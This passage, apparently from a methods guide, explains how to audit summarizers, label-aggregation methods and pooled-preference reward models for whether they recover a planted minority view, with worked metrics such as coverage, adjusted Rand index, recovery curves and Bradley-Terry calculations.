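For text, the auditor needs units small enough to be either present or absent. *ThreadSumm* (Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal, 2026), a method for summarizing online discussions, uses "atomic content units", self-contained statements that can't be split further without losing their meaning. The running example's stance, reason and exception already have roughly this form. The auditor can mark each one as present, contradicted or absent in a summary, as when checking the contributors' texts. Proposition coverage is the number present divided by three.

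The auditor should report contradictions separately from coverage. The summary "A minority wanted the assistant to raise family duty in every case, because nobody can opt out of it" contains the stance and the reason, so its coverage is 67%. A summary that only leaves out the exception has the same coverage, but this one also implies that the minority wants the assistant to remind people of what they owe a parent who abused them, a view the minority rejects.

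Some measures use a similarity score instead of a reader's judgment. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes finding the clause in a summary closest in meaning to each group's contributions and flagging any group whose best score is below 0.7. He would adjust this threshold to match human judgments. A similarity score is risky here because opposite statements, such as "the assistant should raise family duty" and "the assistant should not raise family duty", can share nearly all their words. Checking whether one text implies another is safer, though not perfect. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, compared automatic methods with human judgments of whether a product review supported a sentence in a summary. The best method, which tested for implication, had a balanced accuracy of 80%, compared with 65%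 for counting shared words. Newer models probably do better, but an auditor still has to validate any automated judge.

Malon's own measure can give a summary a lower score for including a minority's view. It finds the proportion of reviews that imply each statement in the summary and averages these proportions, counting trivial or repeated statements as zero. On a divisive item in the running example, 78% of the texts support the majority's position, so a summary with only that position scores 0.78. Adding the minority's stance, which 22% support, lowers the average to 0.50. Adding the minority's reason, which appears in 13.5% of the texts, lowers it to 0.38. The score measures how widely people share the opinions in a summary, and it should not serve as a measure of recovery because it falls as the summary recovers more of the minority's view.

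The wording of the question given to a judge also matters. The benchmark OP-Bench groups many users by opinion and has a language model predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a response to each of 60 questions represents each user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the original prompt asks whether a single user would feel that the whole response represents their view. Under that wording, a response that takes one side often scores higher than one that sets out several. An auditor who wants to know whether a summary contains the minority's view should ask the judge that question directly.

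### Size: stated support and recovered members

The minority size a pipeline should report depends on the data it receives. A summarizer given only the texts on one divisive item should report the 22% that take the minority's stance, including those that do so by a slip. For a pipeline given each contributor's answers to all 40 items, the cluster's true 15% is a fair target.

Many summaries describe the minority's size only as "some" or "a minority". For these, the auditor can ask several readers who haven't seen the answer key to estimate the minority's share after reading the summary. If their median estimate is 40% and the true figure is 22%, the error is +18 percentage points. Keeping the sign distinguishes exaggerating the minority's size from understating it, which an average of absolute errors would not do.

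When positions lie on a scale, an output can also weaken a view without deleting it. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing which reviews a summarizer reads, uses Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of opinion that has been moved by how far it has moved. Suppose 85% of contributors want the assistant never to raise duty, 15% want it always to do so, and nobody takes the middle position, which is to raise it only on request. A summary that places the 15% in the middle has moved them one step, for a distance of 0.15. A summary that places everyone at "never" has moved them two steps, for a distance of 0.30. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, does not depend on the order of the positions and is 0.15 for both summaries.

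Correct totals can also hide errors about what each group believes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equal-sized groups, with 80% of one and 20% of the other favouring option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% support overall, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Some pipelines sort contributors into groups, and the auditor can then check the membership. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of contributors. Let *N* be the number of all possible pairs, *P* the number of pairs in the same true group, *Q* the number in the same recovered group, and *T* the number in the same group both times. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, give the formula as

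adjusted Rand index = 2(*NT* − *PQ*) ÷ [*N*(*P* + *Q*) − 2*PQ*]

A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated groupings score 0 on average. Suppose the planted minority has 30 people and a pipeline reports a dissenting group of 30, but only 15 of those reported are planted. Then *N* = 19,900, *P* and *Q* are both 14,800, and *T* = 12,250, so the index is 0.33.

The adjusted Rand index can be high even when the pipeline fails to recover the minority. Suppose the majority consists of two camps of 85, and the pipeline finds both camps but puts all 30 planted contributors into one of them. The index is then 0.74. Warrens and van der Hoef explain that a group's weight depends on its number of pairs, which grows roughly with the square of its size. The minority is 15% of the people but supplies only 435 of the 7,575 pairs within true groups, or about 6%. When some groups are small, Romano, Nguyen and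 colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend adjusted mutual information, which measures how much about a contributor's true group can be inferred from their recovered one. That is good advice for choosing between two imperfect groupings, but in this example adjusted mutual information is about 0.80, even higher than the adjusted Rand index.

The auditor therefore has to check the planted cluster separately, measuring both whether its members stayed together and what share of the recovered group they make up. Warrens and van der Hoef describe a single-cluster index, the share of the cluster's pairs that stay together. In this example it equals a perfect 1, because all 30 people ended up in the same group. But only 30 of the 115 people in that group, or 26%, are planted. Nowak's single score for hidden moral types likewise does not show what happened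 to the smallest type.

### Influence: runs with and without the cluster

To measure influence, the auditor runs the pipeline on the planted population and on the null population, scores both outputs in the same way, and subtracts:

influence = recovery with the cluster − recovery without it

If 95 of 100 summaries of the planted population contain the reason, and 10 of 100 summaries of the null population do, the cluster's influence on that proposition is 85 percentage points. Subtracting the null rate also removes false recoveries, in which the pipeline supplies the minority's position by itself. Dividing the difference by 0.90, the largest value possible when the null rate is 10%, rescales it to a maximum of 100%. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance in the same way.

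Zaghouani proposes a related test for real deliberations, "knockout regeneration", in which the system deletes the contributions that seem to have produced a clause and then regenerates the text. It suits real data because it doesn't require knowing the contributors' true values. In a simulation, the null population is better because it keeps all 200 texts. Deleting 30 of them would shorten the summarizer's input, and the summary may change for that reason alone.

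A language model can produce different summaries from identical input, so the auditor needs repeated runs in each condition to find out how often the proposition appears.

### Recovery curves and uncertainty

A recovery curve shows how large a cluster has to be before the pipeline recovers it. The auditor repeats the audit at several cluster shares, keeping the number of contributors, their consistency, the items and the pipeline's settings the same, and plots recovery against share. The table gives invented results for one proposition, the planted reason, from 100 runs at each share and 100 on the null population. The planted reason appeared in 10 of the null-population runs.

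| Cluster share | Runs containing the reason, out of 100 | After subtracting the null population's 10 | Lower bound of the difference (one-sided 95%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 6 points | −2 points |
| 10% | 47 | 37 points | 27 points |
| 15% | 78 | 68 points | 60 points |
| 20% | 95 | 85 points | 79 points |
| 30% | 99 | 89 points | 84 points |

Suppose the auditor decided beforehand that "reliable" means an influence of at least 75 points at the lower bound. The smallest tested share that qualifies is 20%, so the 15% cluster in the running example falls short even though its reason appears in more than three-quarters of the summaries. At 5%, the result could be due to chance. The true threshold probably lies between 15% and 20%, and further runs at 16% to 19% would narrow it down. Each proposition has its own curve, and the exception may well need a larger cluster than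 the stance.

Ivey and colleagues ran the closest published equivalent, varying a planted minority from 10% to 50% of 150 annotators and the number of labels per item from 3 to 15. When the minority was 30% of annotators, their model reached 92% accuracy for the minority with five labels per item. At 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. Five labels at 30% and 15 labels at 10% both give an average of 1.5 minority labels per item, but the proportion of items with no minority label rises from 17% to 21%. Saying that a method "recovers minorities of 30%" therefore means little without the number of labels per item.

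A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often a pipeline recovers the minority. If it recovers the minority in none of 20 runs, the true recovery rate could still be about 14%. At a true rate *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* reaches 13.9%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. By the same arithmetic, 20 recoveries in 20 runs show only that the true rate is probably above 86%. An auditor who wants to rule out a recovery rate of 5% at the same confidence level needs 59 runs without a recovery.

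This arithmetic assumes that runs are independent, but runs on the same input can share an error. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had language models predict five times how each respondent to a US election survey voted, then compared ways of combining the five predictions. Llama's runs disagreed on 10 to 16% of the voters, yet changing how they were combined moved the error for its worst-predicted group by at most 1.4 percentage points. When a model misjudged a voter, it usually did so in most of its runs. The study used real demographic groups, but the same problem can affect planted ones. A hundred summaries of one set of 200 texts show how much the summarizer varies, but very little about whether another set with the same planted values would give better results.

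The auditor should therefore generate several populations, each with new slips, new wording and a new order of texts, and run the pipeline several times on each. Suppose the auditor runs it ten times on each of ten populations, and it recovers the minority every time in six populations and never in the other four. The overall rate is 60%, but the evidence is closer to ten observations than to a hundred, so the auditor should calculate the margin of error from the variation between populations. The bounds in the table hold only if each of the 100 runs used a new population.

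### What a pipeline owes a minority

A recovery score measures what happened to the minority's view, but people who agree on the score can still disagree about whether the result is acceptable. At least four standards for judging this are in use.

Majority rule is easiest to defend for a single decision that can't be split. When a user asks about a job abroad, the assistant either raises her duty to her frail mother or doesn't, and following the 170 disappoints fewer people than following the 30. But across all eight divisive items, the same 30 people lose every time. An auditor also can't assume that a pipeline satisfies majority rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 proof that the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, and that the resulting rankings often violate majority preferences. The Borda count is a voting rule that adds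 up points for each option's place in voters' rankings.

Coverage requires every view to appear. It suits a summary, whose readers may want to weigh an argument however few people made it. Wu and Bodhwani call this aim Overton pluralism and add that people must actually hold the views, so a model can't satisfy it by inventing perspectives. Since 200 contributors may have 200 slightly different views, coverage needs a cutoff. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) draws on a theory from voting research called justified representation. If a text has room for *k* positions and the population has *n* members, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people deserves representation. Whether the minority qualifies can therefore depend on the summary's length. With 200 contributors and room for five positions, a group needs 40 members, and the planted cluster is too small. With room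 for seven, a group needs 29, and the cluster qualifies.

Counting views equally also hides which views a text leaves out. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* compares AI-written statements with Swiss parties' press releases by their coverage gap, the fraction of opinion clusters that one text covers minus the fraction that the other covers. The opinions came from simulated lawmakers, and the clusters emerged from the simulation. A statement that covers four of five clusters scores 0.2 higher than a press release that covers three, even if the press release covers the one cluster that the statement misses.

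Proportional representation gives each group influence in proportion to its size. Over a series of decisions, a 15% minority would get its way on about 15% of the disputed ones, or 1.2 of the eight divisive items. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) presents ranking rules under which every group's average satisfaction is at least linear in its size. A summary is proportional if it reports the right numbers, which Wu and Bodhwani call distributional pluralism. Proportionality can't decide a single isolated yes-or-no question, though, and a rule that only counts items could satisfy it by giving the minority the disputed item it cares about least.

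The remaining standard is how well the worst-off group fares. For each group, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, divide the satisfaction it would get from its own best option by the satisfaction it actually gets, so 1 is ideal and higher is worse. In the running example, suppose the minority rates a reply that puts the user's choice first at 0.2 out of 1, one that raises duty at 1, and a compromise at 0.7. The majority rates them 1, 0.3 and 0.8. The reply that puts choice first has the highest average, 0.88 against 0.785 for the compromise, but leaves the minority with a ratio of 5. The compromise wins under this standard because its ratios are only 1.43 for the minority and 1.25 for the majority. Critics can object that a small group with strong preferences has changed the outcome for everyone else.

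Brodkey and colleagues partly avoid that conflict by giving different groups different responses. With real people's ratings of four coffees, the average ratio for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that treated everyone alike. A chatbot with information about its users can do this, but a published summary has to be the same for all readers.

The next table applies the four standards to three possible sets of labels for the eight divisive items. Coverage here means that each group's position prevails at least once.

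| Labels on the 8 divisive items | Majority rule | Coverage | Proportion | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for the majority | Passes | Fails | Fails: the minority gets 0 of its 1.2 items | Fails: the minority gets nothing |
| 7 for the majority, 1 for the minority | Fails on one item | Passes | Passes, as nearly as whole items allow | Weak: the minority gets 12.5% |
| 4 for each | Fails on four items | Passes | Fails: the minority gets over three times its share | Passes: neither group can gain without the other falling below half |

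No set of labels passes under every standard, so an auditor who reports only "pass" or "fail" has chosen a standard without saying which. The choice can also be part of a formula, as in Zaghouani's coverage score, where the user can weight groups equally or by size. A summary that represents the majority perfectly and the minority not at all would score 0.50 with equal weights and 0.85 with weights by size.

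Thakur and colleagues found the same effect with naturally occurring disagreements in reviews of hotels, cars and services for online sellers. They compared a method that picks reviews to match the overall distribution of opinion with one that picks them for variety. When a panel of five language models judged whether the answers showed how common each view was, the matching method led by eight percentage points. When the panel judged only whether the answers mentioned all perspectives, the two methods performed about equally.

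Under every standard except coverage, a minority can be overrepresented. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* argues for equal approval from both sides of a political issue because people would choose that target if they didn't know which side they would be on, but it accepts that this gives the smaller side proportionally more representation. In the running example, splitting the weight equally between the groups would give each planted contributor 5.7 times the weight of a majority contributor (170 ÷ 30). Some people would accept that weighting for a statement meant to reconcile two camps, but it would be seriously misleading in a report to a developer on what users want.

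A summarizer could pass an audit that scores only omissions by describing every question as evenly split and adding a list of likely objections, whatever the contributors wrote. The null population exposes objections that nobody made, and the signed size error exposes the false even split. The auditor should also check that the summary includes the majority's position and reports its content and size correctly, because a pipeline adjusted to protect the minority of 30 may misreport the majority of 170.

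## Testing majority voting and label aggregation

Labels are the easiest output to audit because most of the result follows from arithmetic. If all 200 contributors in the running example voted on every item, the planted answer would get about 44 votes on each divisive item and would never win. But few developers pay for 200 labels per item. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses a hate-speech dataset with five labels per comment, the same number that Ivey and colleagues simulated. With only five labels, the result depends on which contributors label the item.

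### Five votes per item

Suppose the developer draws five contributors at random for each item and records the more frequent answer. Five draws from 200 people are nearly independent, so the binomial formula is accurate enough. The chance that none of the five belongs to the planted cluster is

0.85⁵ = 0.44

so 44% of items never reach anyone in the minority. Each vote on a divisive item goes to the planted answer with probability 0.22 (44 in 200). The planted answer needs three, four or five votes to win, and the chance of that is

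10 × 0.22³ × 0.78² + 5 × 0.22⁴ × 0.78 + 0.22⁵ = 0.0648 + 0.0091 + 0.0005 = 0.074

On the other 32 items, both groups want the same answer. Each vote is right with probability 0.9, and the majority of five is right with probability 0.991. The minority's accuracy over all 40 items is therefore

(8 × 0.074 + 32 × 0.991) ÷ 40 = 0.81

Yet the minority's position wins only about 7% of disputed items. In the null population, the planted answer gets votes only from slips. Replacing 0.22 with 0.1 in the formula gives a win rate of 0.9%, so the cluster's influence is about 6.6 percentage points.

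Most of the cluster's few wins are luck. Planted contributors make up at least three of the five voters on only 2.7% of items, so the planted answer would win only that often if nobody made mistakes. The remaining wins happen only when majority contributors choose the planted answer by mistake, and this noise makes majority voting look more favourable to the minority than it is. A single run is also weak evidence, because the cluster wins none of its eight divisive items in about 54% of runs.

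Collecting more labels has two opposite effects.

| Labels per item | No planted contributor votes | Planted answer wins | Planted answer wins in the null population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 22% | 10% |
| 3 | 61% | 12% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 44% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 9% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |

With 15 labels per item, at least one cluster member votes on 91% of the items, but the cluster is outvoted on nearly all the divisive ones. A larger vote cancels random errors but strengthens any tendency most voters share. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related case, in which annotators judge items about one group of people more harshly than items about another. When the annotators all lean the same way, the upper bound on the bias of a small crowd's vote grows with the square root of the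 number of voters. For example, if every annotator calls comments about one group toxic 60% of the time and comments about another 50% of the time, the 10-point gap becomes 18 points in a vote of five and 29 points in a vote of 15.

### Estimating whom to trust

Majority voting gives careless and careful annotators the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rate from the answers alone. Its example is a patient record, in which observers make errors and the patient's true response is unknown.

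Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe a simplified version in which each annotator has a single ability *p*, the probability of giving the true label to any item. (The full model gives each annotator a table of error rates, so that someone can be good at spotting toxic comments but poor at recognizing harmless ones.) Starting from a first guess at the labels, the method alternates between two steps:

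1. It takes the current labels as correct and sets each annotator's ability to the share of their answers that match.
2. It takes those abilities as correct and recomputes the labels, giving each vote a weight of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

The method repeats the steps until the labels stop changing. An annotator with an ability of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and gets a weight of zero. An annotator below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so the method counts their vote for the opposite label.

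*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced MACE, a model in which an annotator either tries or spams on each item. An annotator who tries always gives the true label, while one who spams answers from a fixed personal habit, such as clicking the first option. An annotator's competence is the probability of trying. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that people who try still make mistakes, but the simplification helps the model isolate answers that have nothing to do with the truth. On three language tasks with expert answers, MACE's best competence estimates correlated with annotators' actual accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a measure of how often annotators agreed with one another.

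Both models assume one true label per item. Neither has any way to represent an item on which two groups hold different true positions.

### Consistent dissent counted as error

In the running example, members of both groups slip on 10% of items, so they are equally reliable. Suppose everyone answers all 40 items and the pooled labels follow the majority. A majority contributor matches those labels 90% of the time. A planted contributor matches them on 90% of the 32 shared items but only 10% of the 8 divisive ones, or 74% overall. The simplified Dawid-Skene model would estimate ability at about 0.90 for majority contributors and 0.74 for planted ones, and weight their votes at 2.20 and 1.05. If spammers pick either label equally often, MACE would estimate their competence at about 0.80 and 0.48.

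These weights can reverse the result of a simple vote. Suppose a divisive item goes to three planted contributors and two majority contributors, and each gives their own group's answer. The planted answer wins a simple vote three to two, making this one of the few items the minority would win. With the Dawid-Skene weights, the planted answer loses 3.1 to 4.4.

If more than half of the items were divisive, planted contributors would match the pooled labels less than half the time and their weights would turn negative. Dawid-Skene would then count a planted contributor's vote for raising family duty as evidence against raising it. MACE would at most give such votes no weight, because the lowest competence it can assign an annotator is zero.

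An auditor needs more data to test these models than to test a simple vote. Five labels on each of 40 items make 200 labels, or one per contributor, which is too few to judge a contributor's reliability. The auditor should either have each contributor label many more items or generate a longer list with the same proportion of divisive items.

Developers may also use agreement scores to decide whose work to discard. A filter that removed everyone who matched the pooled label on fewer than 32 of the 40 items would remove about 25 of the 30 planted contributors but only about 3 of the other 170. The cluster's share of contributors would fall from 15% to under 3% before any further aggregation. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports this danger in real data after testing MACE and two other kinds of filter on subjective tasks. Most spammers' answers closely resembled those of good annotators,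 and spammers were often less random than everyone else. Filters that looked for unusual behaviour therefore risked removing sincere people with minority opinions.

MACE also lets a developer leave the least certain items unlabelled. On one of Hovy and colleagues' tasks, dropping the least certain 10% raised accuracy from 93% to 95%. In a population with a planted minority, the items on which the minority differs get more conflicting votes than the others, so this option would tend to drop those items.

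### The NUTMEG experiment

Ivey and colleagues built NUTMEG by changing one assumption in MACE. In NUTMEG, each item has a separate true label for each group, and an annotator who tries to label correctly gives their own group's label. A minority member who disagrees with the majority but agrees with other minority members therefore keeps a high competence score.

The researchers tested NUTMEG on their 150 simulated annotators, split 80 to 20 between majority and minority, with average spam rates from 0 to 25%. Each of the 500 items received five labels, for a total of 2,500, or about 17 per annotator. They compared NUTMEG with majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related statistical models, Learning from Crowds and Bayesian Classifier Combination.

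As divisive items became more common, the other five methods lost accuracy on the minority's labels, but NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups, though less so for the minority, which supplied only a quarter as much data. Raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority by an average of 4.22%.

The other methods were bound to decline, because a single label cannot match two groups that disagree. With no spam and five votes per item, majority voting would choose a 20% minority's label on only 5.8% of the divisive items, by the binomial formula. NUTMEG mostly passed the harder test of telling dissent from spam. Its estimate of how many items were divisive followed the true figure, but was too high when very few were divisive and too low when nearly all were. Its estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence,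 compared with 0.58 for MACE.

Those correlations did not differ significantly between minority and majority members. MACE could still have rated one group lower, because lowering every member's score by the same amount does not change the correlation within a group. An auditor should therefore also compare the two groups' average competence scores, which should be equal in the running example.

Even NUTMEG needs many more labels to recover a smaller minority. At an average spam rate of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to recover a 10% minority as well as it recovered a 30% minority from five. For 500 items, that means over 7,500 labels instead of 2,500. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items, rather than simply buying more labels. If a developer reserved two of each item's five labels for the 10% minority, each item would get two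 minority labels, compared with an average of 1.5 from 15 random draws.

Random assignment also leaves some items without a minority annotator. NUTMEG guesses the minority's label for such an item by averaging its minority estimates for other items that have minority votes and the same estimated majority label. Ivey and colleagues left these guesses out when they trained classifiers on real ratings. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted different groups' politeness ratings better than those trained on majority votes, MACE labels or raw ratings. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others.

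NUTMEG also receives every annotator's group membership as an input, which many developers would lack. The experiment shows that it can recover a known minority's views, but not that it can discover a hidden minority. In the running example, the planted cluster has the same mix of ages and sexes as everyone else. If the developer supplied age groups, the planted cluster would make up about 15% of each, and NUTMEG would most likely return the majority's answer for every group.

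### When the groups are unknown

Even correct group information helps the minority only if the model allows groups to have different true labels. GroupAnno, the model in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021), also receives each annotator's groups, but it treats differences between groups as bias around one true label. In a test with simulated annotators, it recovered the planted biases accurately and used them to improve its estimates of that label. If an auditor gave GroupAnno the running example, it would probably treat the minority's support for family duty as a bias to correct, whereas NUTMEG would preserve that support from the same votes.

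When developers don't know which group each annotator belongs to, they can cluster annotators by how often they agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does this, then trains a classifier to predict labels for each cluster. This method predicted labels better than training on majority votes or modelling every annotator separately, and it needed less computing than separate models. However, better predictions on real datasets do not show that the clusters match groups with shared values. In a known-answer test, developers would plant a minority, withhold its membership, and compare the recovered clusters with the true groups.

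Ivey and colleagues' simulated data would be a poor choice for that test. Each of the 500 items has labels from 5 of the 150 annotators, so two annotators have an average of only 0.45 items in common. Most pairs share no items, so nobody can measure their agreement directly. The running example avoids this problem if all 200 contributors answer all 40 items, but few real datasets are that complete. An auditor should start from complete answers and delete some at random until the overlap matches that in the developer's data.

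### Majority labels and real annotators

Real annotators often disagree with majority labels, though the reasons are harder to establish. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, examined eight labelling tasks using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When labelling whether texts expressed disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3 against the majority label. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of 1,481 annotators also had very low agreement with the majority. These scores probably overstate how much annotators agreed with other people, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority label and the sentiment texts had only about four labels each.

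Some of these annotators may have been careless. In the sentiment data, average agreement was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. Scores varied far more within each racial group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27) than between the two averages. Race would therefore only weakly predict which annotators the majority label fails to represent.

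Annotators' disagreements can be partly predicted from information about them, which is a better sign that the disagreements reflect more than carelessness. Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to predict how offensive individual annotators would find a text on a scale from 0 to 4. Its average error was 0.88 when it was given only the text, and 0.69 when it was also given the annotator's demographics and answers to a short survey about online experiences. Random clicking would not depend on the person in this way. Fleisig and colleagues also argue that when a comment may demean a group, its members are usually well placed to judge the harm but may be a small fraction of the annotators. The minority whose view matters most therefore depends on which group the comment may demean.

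Disagreement can be predictable and still come from a shared misunderstanding of the instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simple set of rules to the safety labels of each of 123 people, who had all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some people had called a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others disagreed about whether a chatbot that changes the subject has done enough, which the instructions left unclear. Demographic groups also differed in their priorities. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority had labelled safe.

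If a whole group misread the instructions in the same way, NUTMEG would preserve their labels just as it would preserve labels that reflect a shared value. An auditor can check for this by planting a second cluster whose members share a misreading. If a pipeline reports both clusters as sincere minorities, the developer needs to ask people for their reasons before treating either result as a difference in values.

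Oesterling and colleagues ran a small known-answer test of their own method. They instructed a language model to label texts as "Alice", who considers content about weapons safe, and then as "Bob", who considers content about drugs safe. The fitted rules correctly showed that Alice objected to drugs and Bob to weapons, so the method can recover what a disagreement is about as well as who disagrees. However, the two sets of labels were already separate, so the test did not show whether the method can find a small group in a larger population.

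### Questions with one right answer

Majority voting can still work well for questions that have one right answer. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) shows when it is the best possible rule. Suppose each item has one of two true labels, and all annotators have the same error rate *e*, below 50%, whichever label is true. If *v* is the share of items with the first label, no other rule recovers more true labels than majority voting as long as *e* < *v* < 1 − *e*. With the running example's 10% error rate, majority voting is optimal for the shared items if each answer is correct on more than 10% of them. Taking the majority of five votes then raises accuracy from 90% for one person to 99.1%.

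Dawid-Skene can do better than majority voting when annotators differ in reliability. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of them (17%) adversarial, on a task where every disagreement was an error. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the true labels and majority voting 87.3%. This lead of 7.1 points shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 when mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, so part of the gain came from correcting for the two annotators who kept contradicting the rest. The planted cluster in the running example is nearly as large a share of the population, and Dawid-Skene would discount its votes on divisive items because they also contradict the majority.

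More elaborate models are not always more accurate, even when each item has one true label. On D-Product, a benchmark with real annotators, Purificato and colleagues report accuracy of 94.0% for Dawid-Skene, 90.5% for majority voting and 69.5% for MACE. Gao and Zhou show theoretically that Dawid-Skene can find the right labels even when most annotators are spammers, a case where majority voting fails, but that majority voting is more robust when Dawid-Skene's assumptions are wrong.

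A developer who wants to use majority voting only for questions with one right answer has to identify those questions first, and five votes per item don't identify them reliably. In the running example, votes split three to two on about 29% of the divisive items and 8% of the shared ones. Shared items are four times as common, so a developer who sent every three-to-two split for review would, on average, flag 2.4 divisive items and 2.6 shared ones, and would miss the other 5.6 divisive items.

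## Testing reward models trained on pooled preferences

A majority vote settles each item separately, and a contributor's view affects only the items they labelled. A reward model learns from comparisons and then scores replies that nobody has compared, so a position that loses in the training data can keep losing in conversations the contributors never saw.

### What one reward model learns from two groups

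The formula for reward models given earlier is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. To fit it, a developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Let *p* be the share of comparisons in which contributors picked A, and *d* the gap *r*_A − *r*_B, so that the model gives A a probability of σ(*d*). The average loss is

−*p* ln σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − σ(*d*))

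The loss has slope σ(*d*) − *p*, so it is lowest where σ(*d*) = *p*, or *d* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). At that point, the gap *d* depends only on *p*.

When the comparisons come from several groups, *p* is an average. If group *u* supplies a share η_u of the comparisons and its members pick A with probability *p*_u, then

*p* = Σ η_u *p*_u

The fitted model reproduces this share-weighted average of the groups' probabilities. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result. The weights are each group's share of the feedback, which can differ from its share of the population. If each of the 30 planted contributors in the running example completed half as many comparisons as everyone else, their weight would fall from 15% to about 8%.

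Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores differs from training one model on pooled preferences, although "preference averaging" could describe either. On a divisive item in the running example, the majority's model would score the reply that respects the user's choice 2.20 points above the other reply, and the cluster's model would score it 2.20 points below. The weighted average puts that reply 1.54 points ahead, compared with 1.27 for the pooled model, so both procedures favour it.

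The two procedures can disagree when one group is more consistent than the other. Suppose the majority picks the choice reply only 60% of the time, while the cluster picks the duty reply 99% of the time. The pooled probability for the choice reply is 0.51, so it narrowly wins. Averaging the separate scores gives 0.85 × 0.41 − 0.15 × 4.60 = −0.34, so the duty reply wins. An auditor who finds that a developer "averages preferences" has to ask which calculation the developer runs.

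### Opposed and indifferent majorities

On a divisive item, such as the one about a job abroad, 78% of the pooled comparisons favor the choice reply, as before. The reward model therefore scores it 1.27 points higher than the reply the cluster prefers.

Now take the question of whether the assistant should mention a parent's religious observances, on which the other 170 contributors toss a coin. The pooled probability for the reply that leaves the observances out is

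0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.44

The gap is −0.24, so the reply the cluster prefers gets the higher score. The cluster's size and consistency are the same in both cases, and only the majority's attitude differs.

| How often the majority picks the reply the cluster rejects | Pooled probability for that reply | Its lead in score | Reply with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.78 | 1.27 | The majority's |
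| 70% | 0.61 | 0.45 | The majority's |
| 57% | 0.50 | 0.00 | Neither |
| 50% | 0.44 | −0.24 | The cluster's |

A 15% cluster therefore wins any pair on which the majority leans against it by less than about 57 to 43. If the majority opposes the cluster's view as firmly as the cluster holds it, the cluster must make up more than half of the population to win. A recovery curve that varies only the cluster's share covers just one row of this table, so the auditor needs a second curve that varies the majority's attitude.

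### More than two replies

When a prompt has several replies, one set of scores usually cannot reproduce every pooled probability. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count. A reply's Borda count here is the average probability that contributors prefer it to the alternatives, so the ranking depends even on replies that nobody wants.

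Suppose the job-abroad question has seven candidate replies: the choice reply, the duty reply and five poor ones. The majority (85% of contributors) ranks choice first, duty second and the poor replies last. The cluster (15%) ranks duty first and choice last. If we ignore slips, the choice reply beats an average of 0.85 × 6 = 5.10 other replies, and the duty reply beats an average of 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15. The duty reply therefore gets the higher score, although 85% of contributors prefer the choice reply. If the developer removes one poor reply, the choice reply scores higher, 4.25 to 4.15.

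An auditor should therefore test the pipeline with the developer's own set of candidate replies. The example also shows how contributors can gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the cluster's members actually ranked the choice reply second and said so, it would win by 5.85 to 5.15, so they have a reason to pretend that they like it least. Simulated contributors answer sincerely unless the auditor instructs some of them not to.

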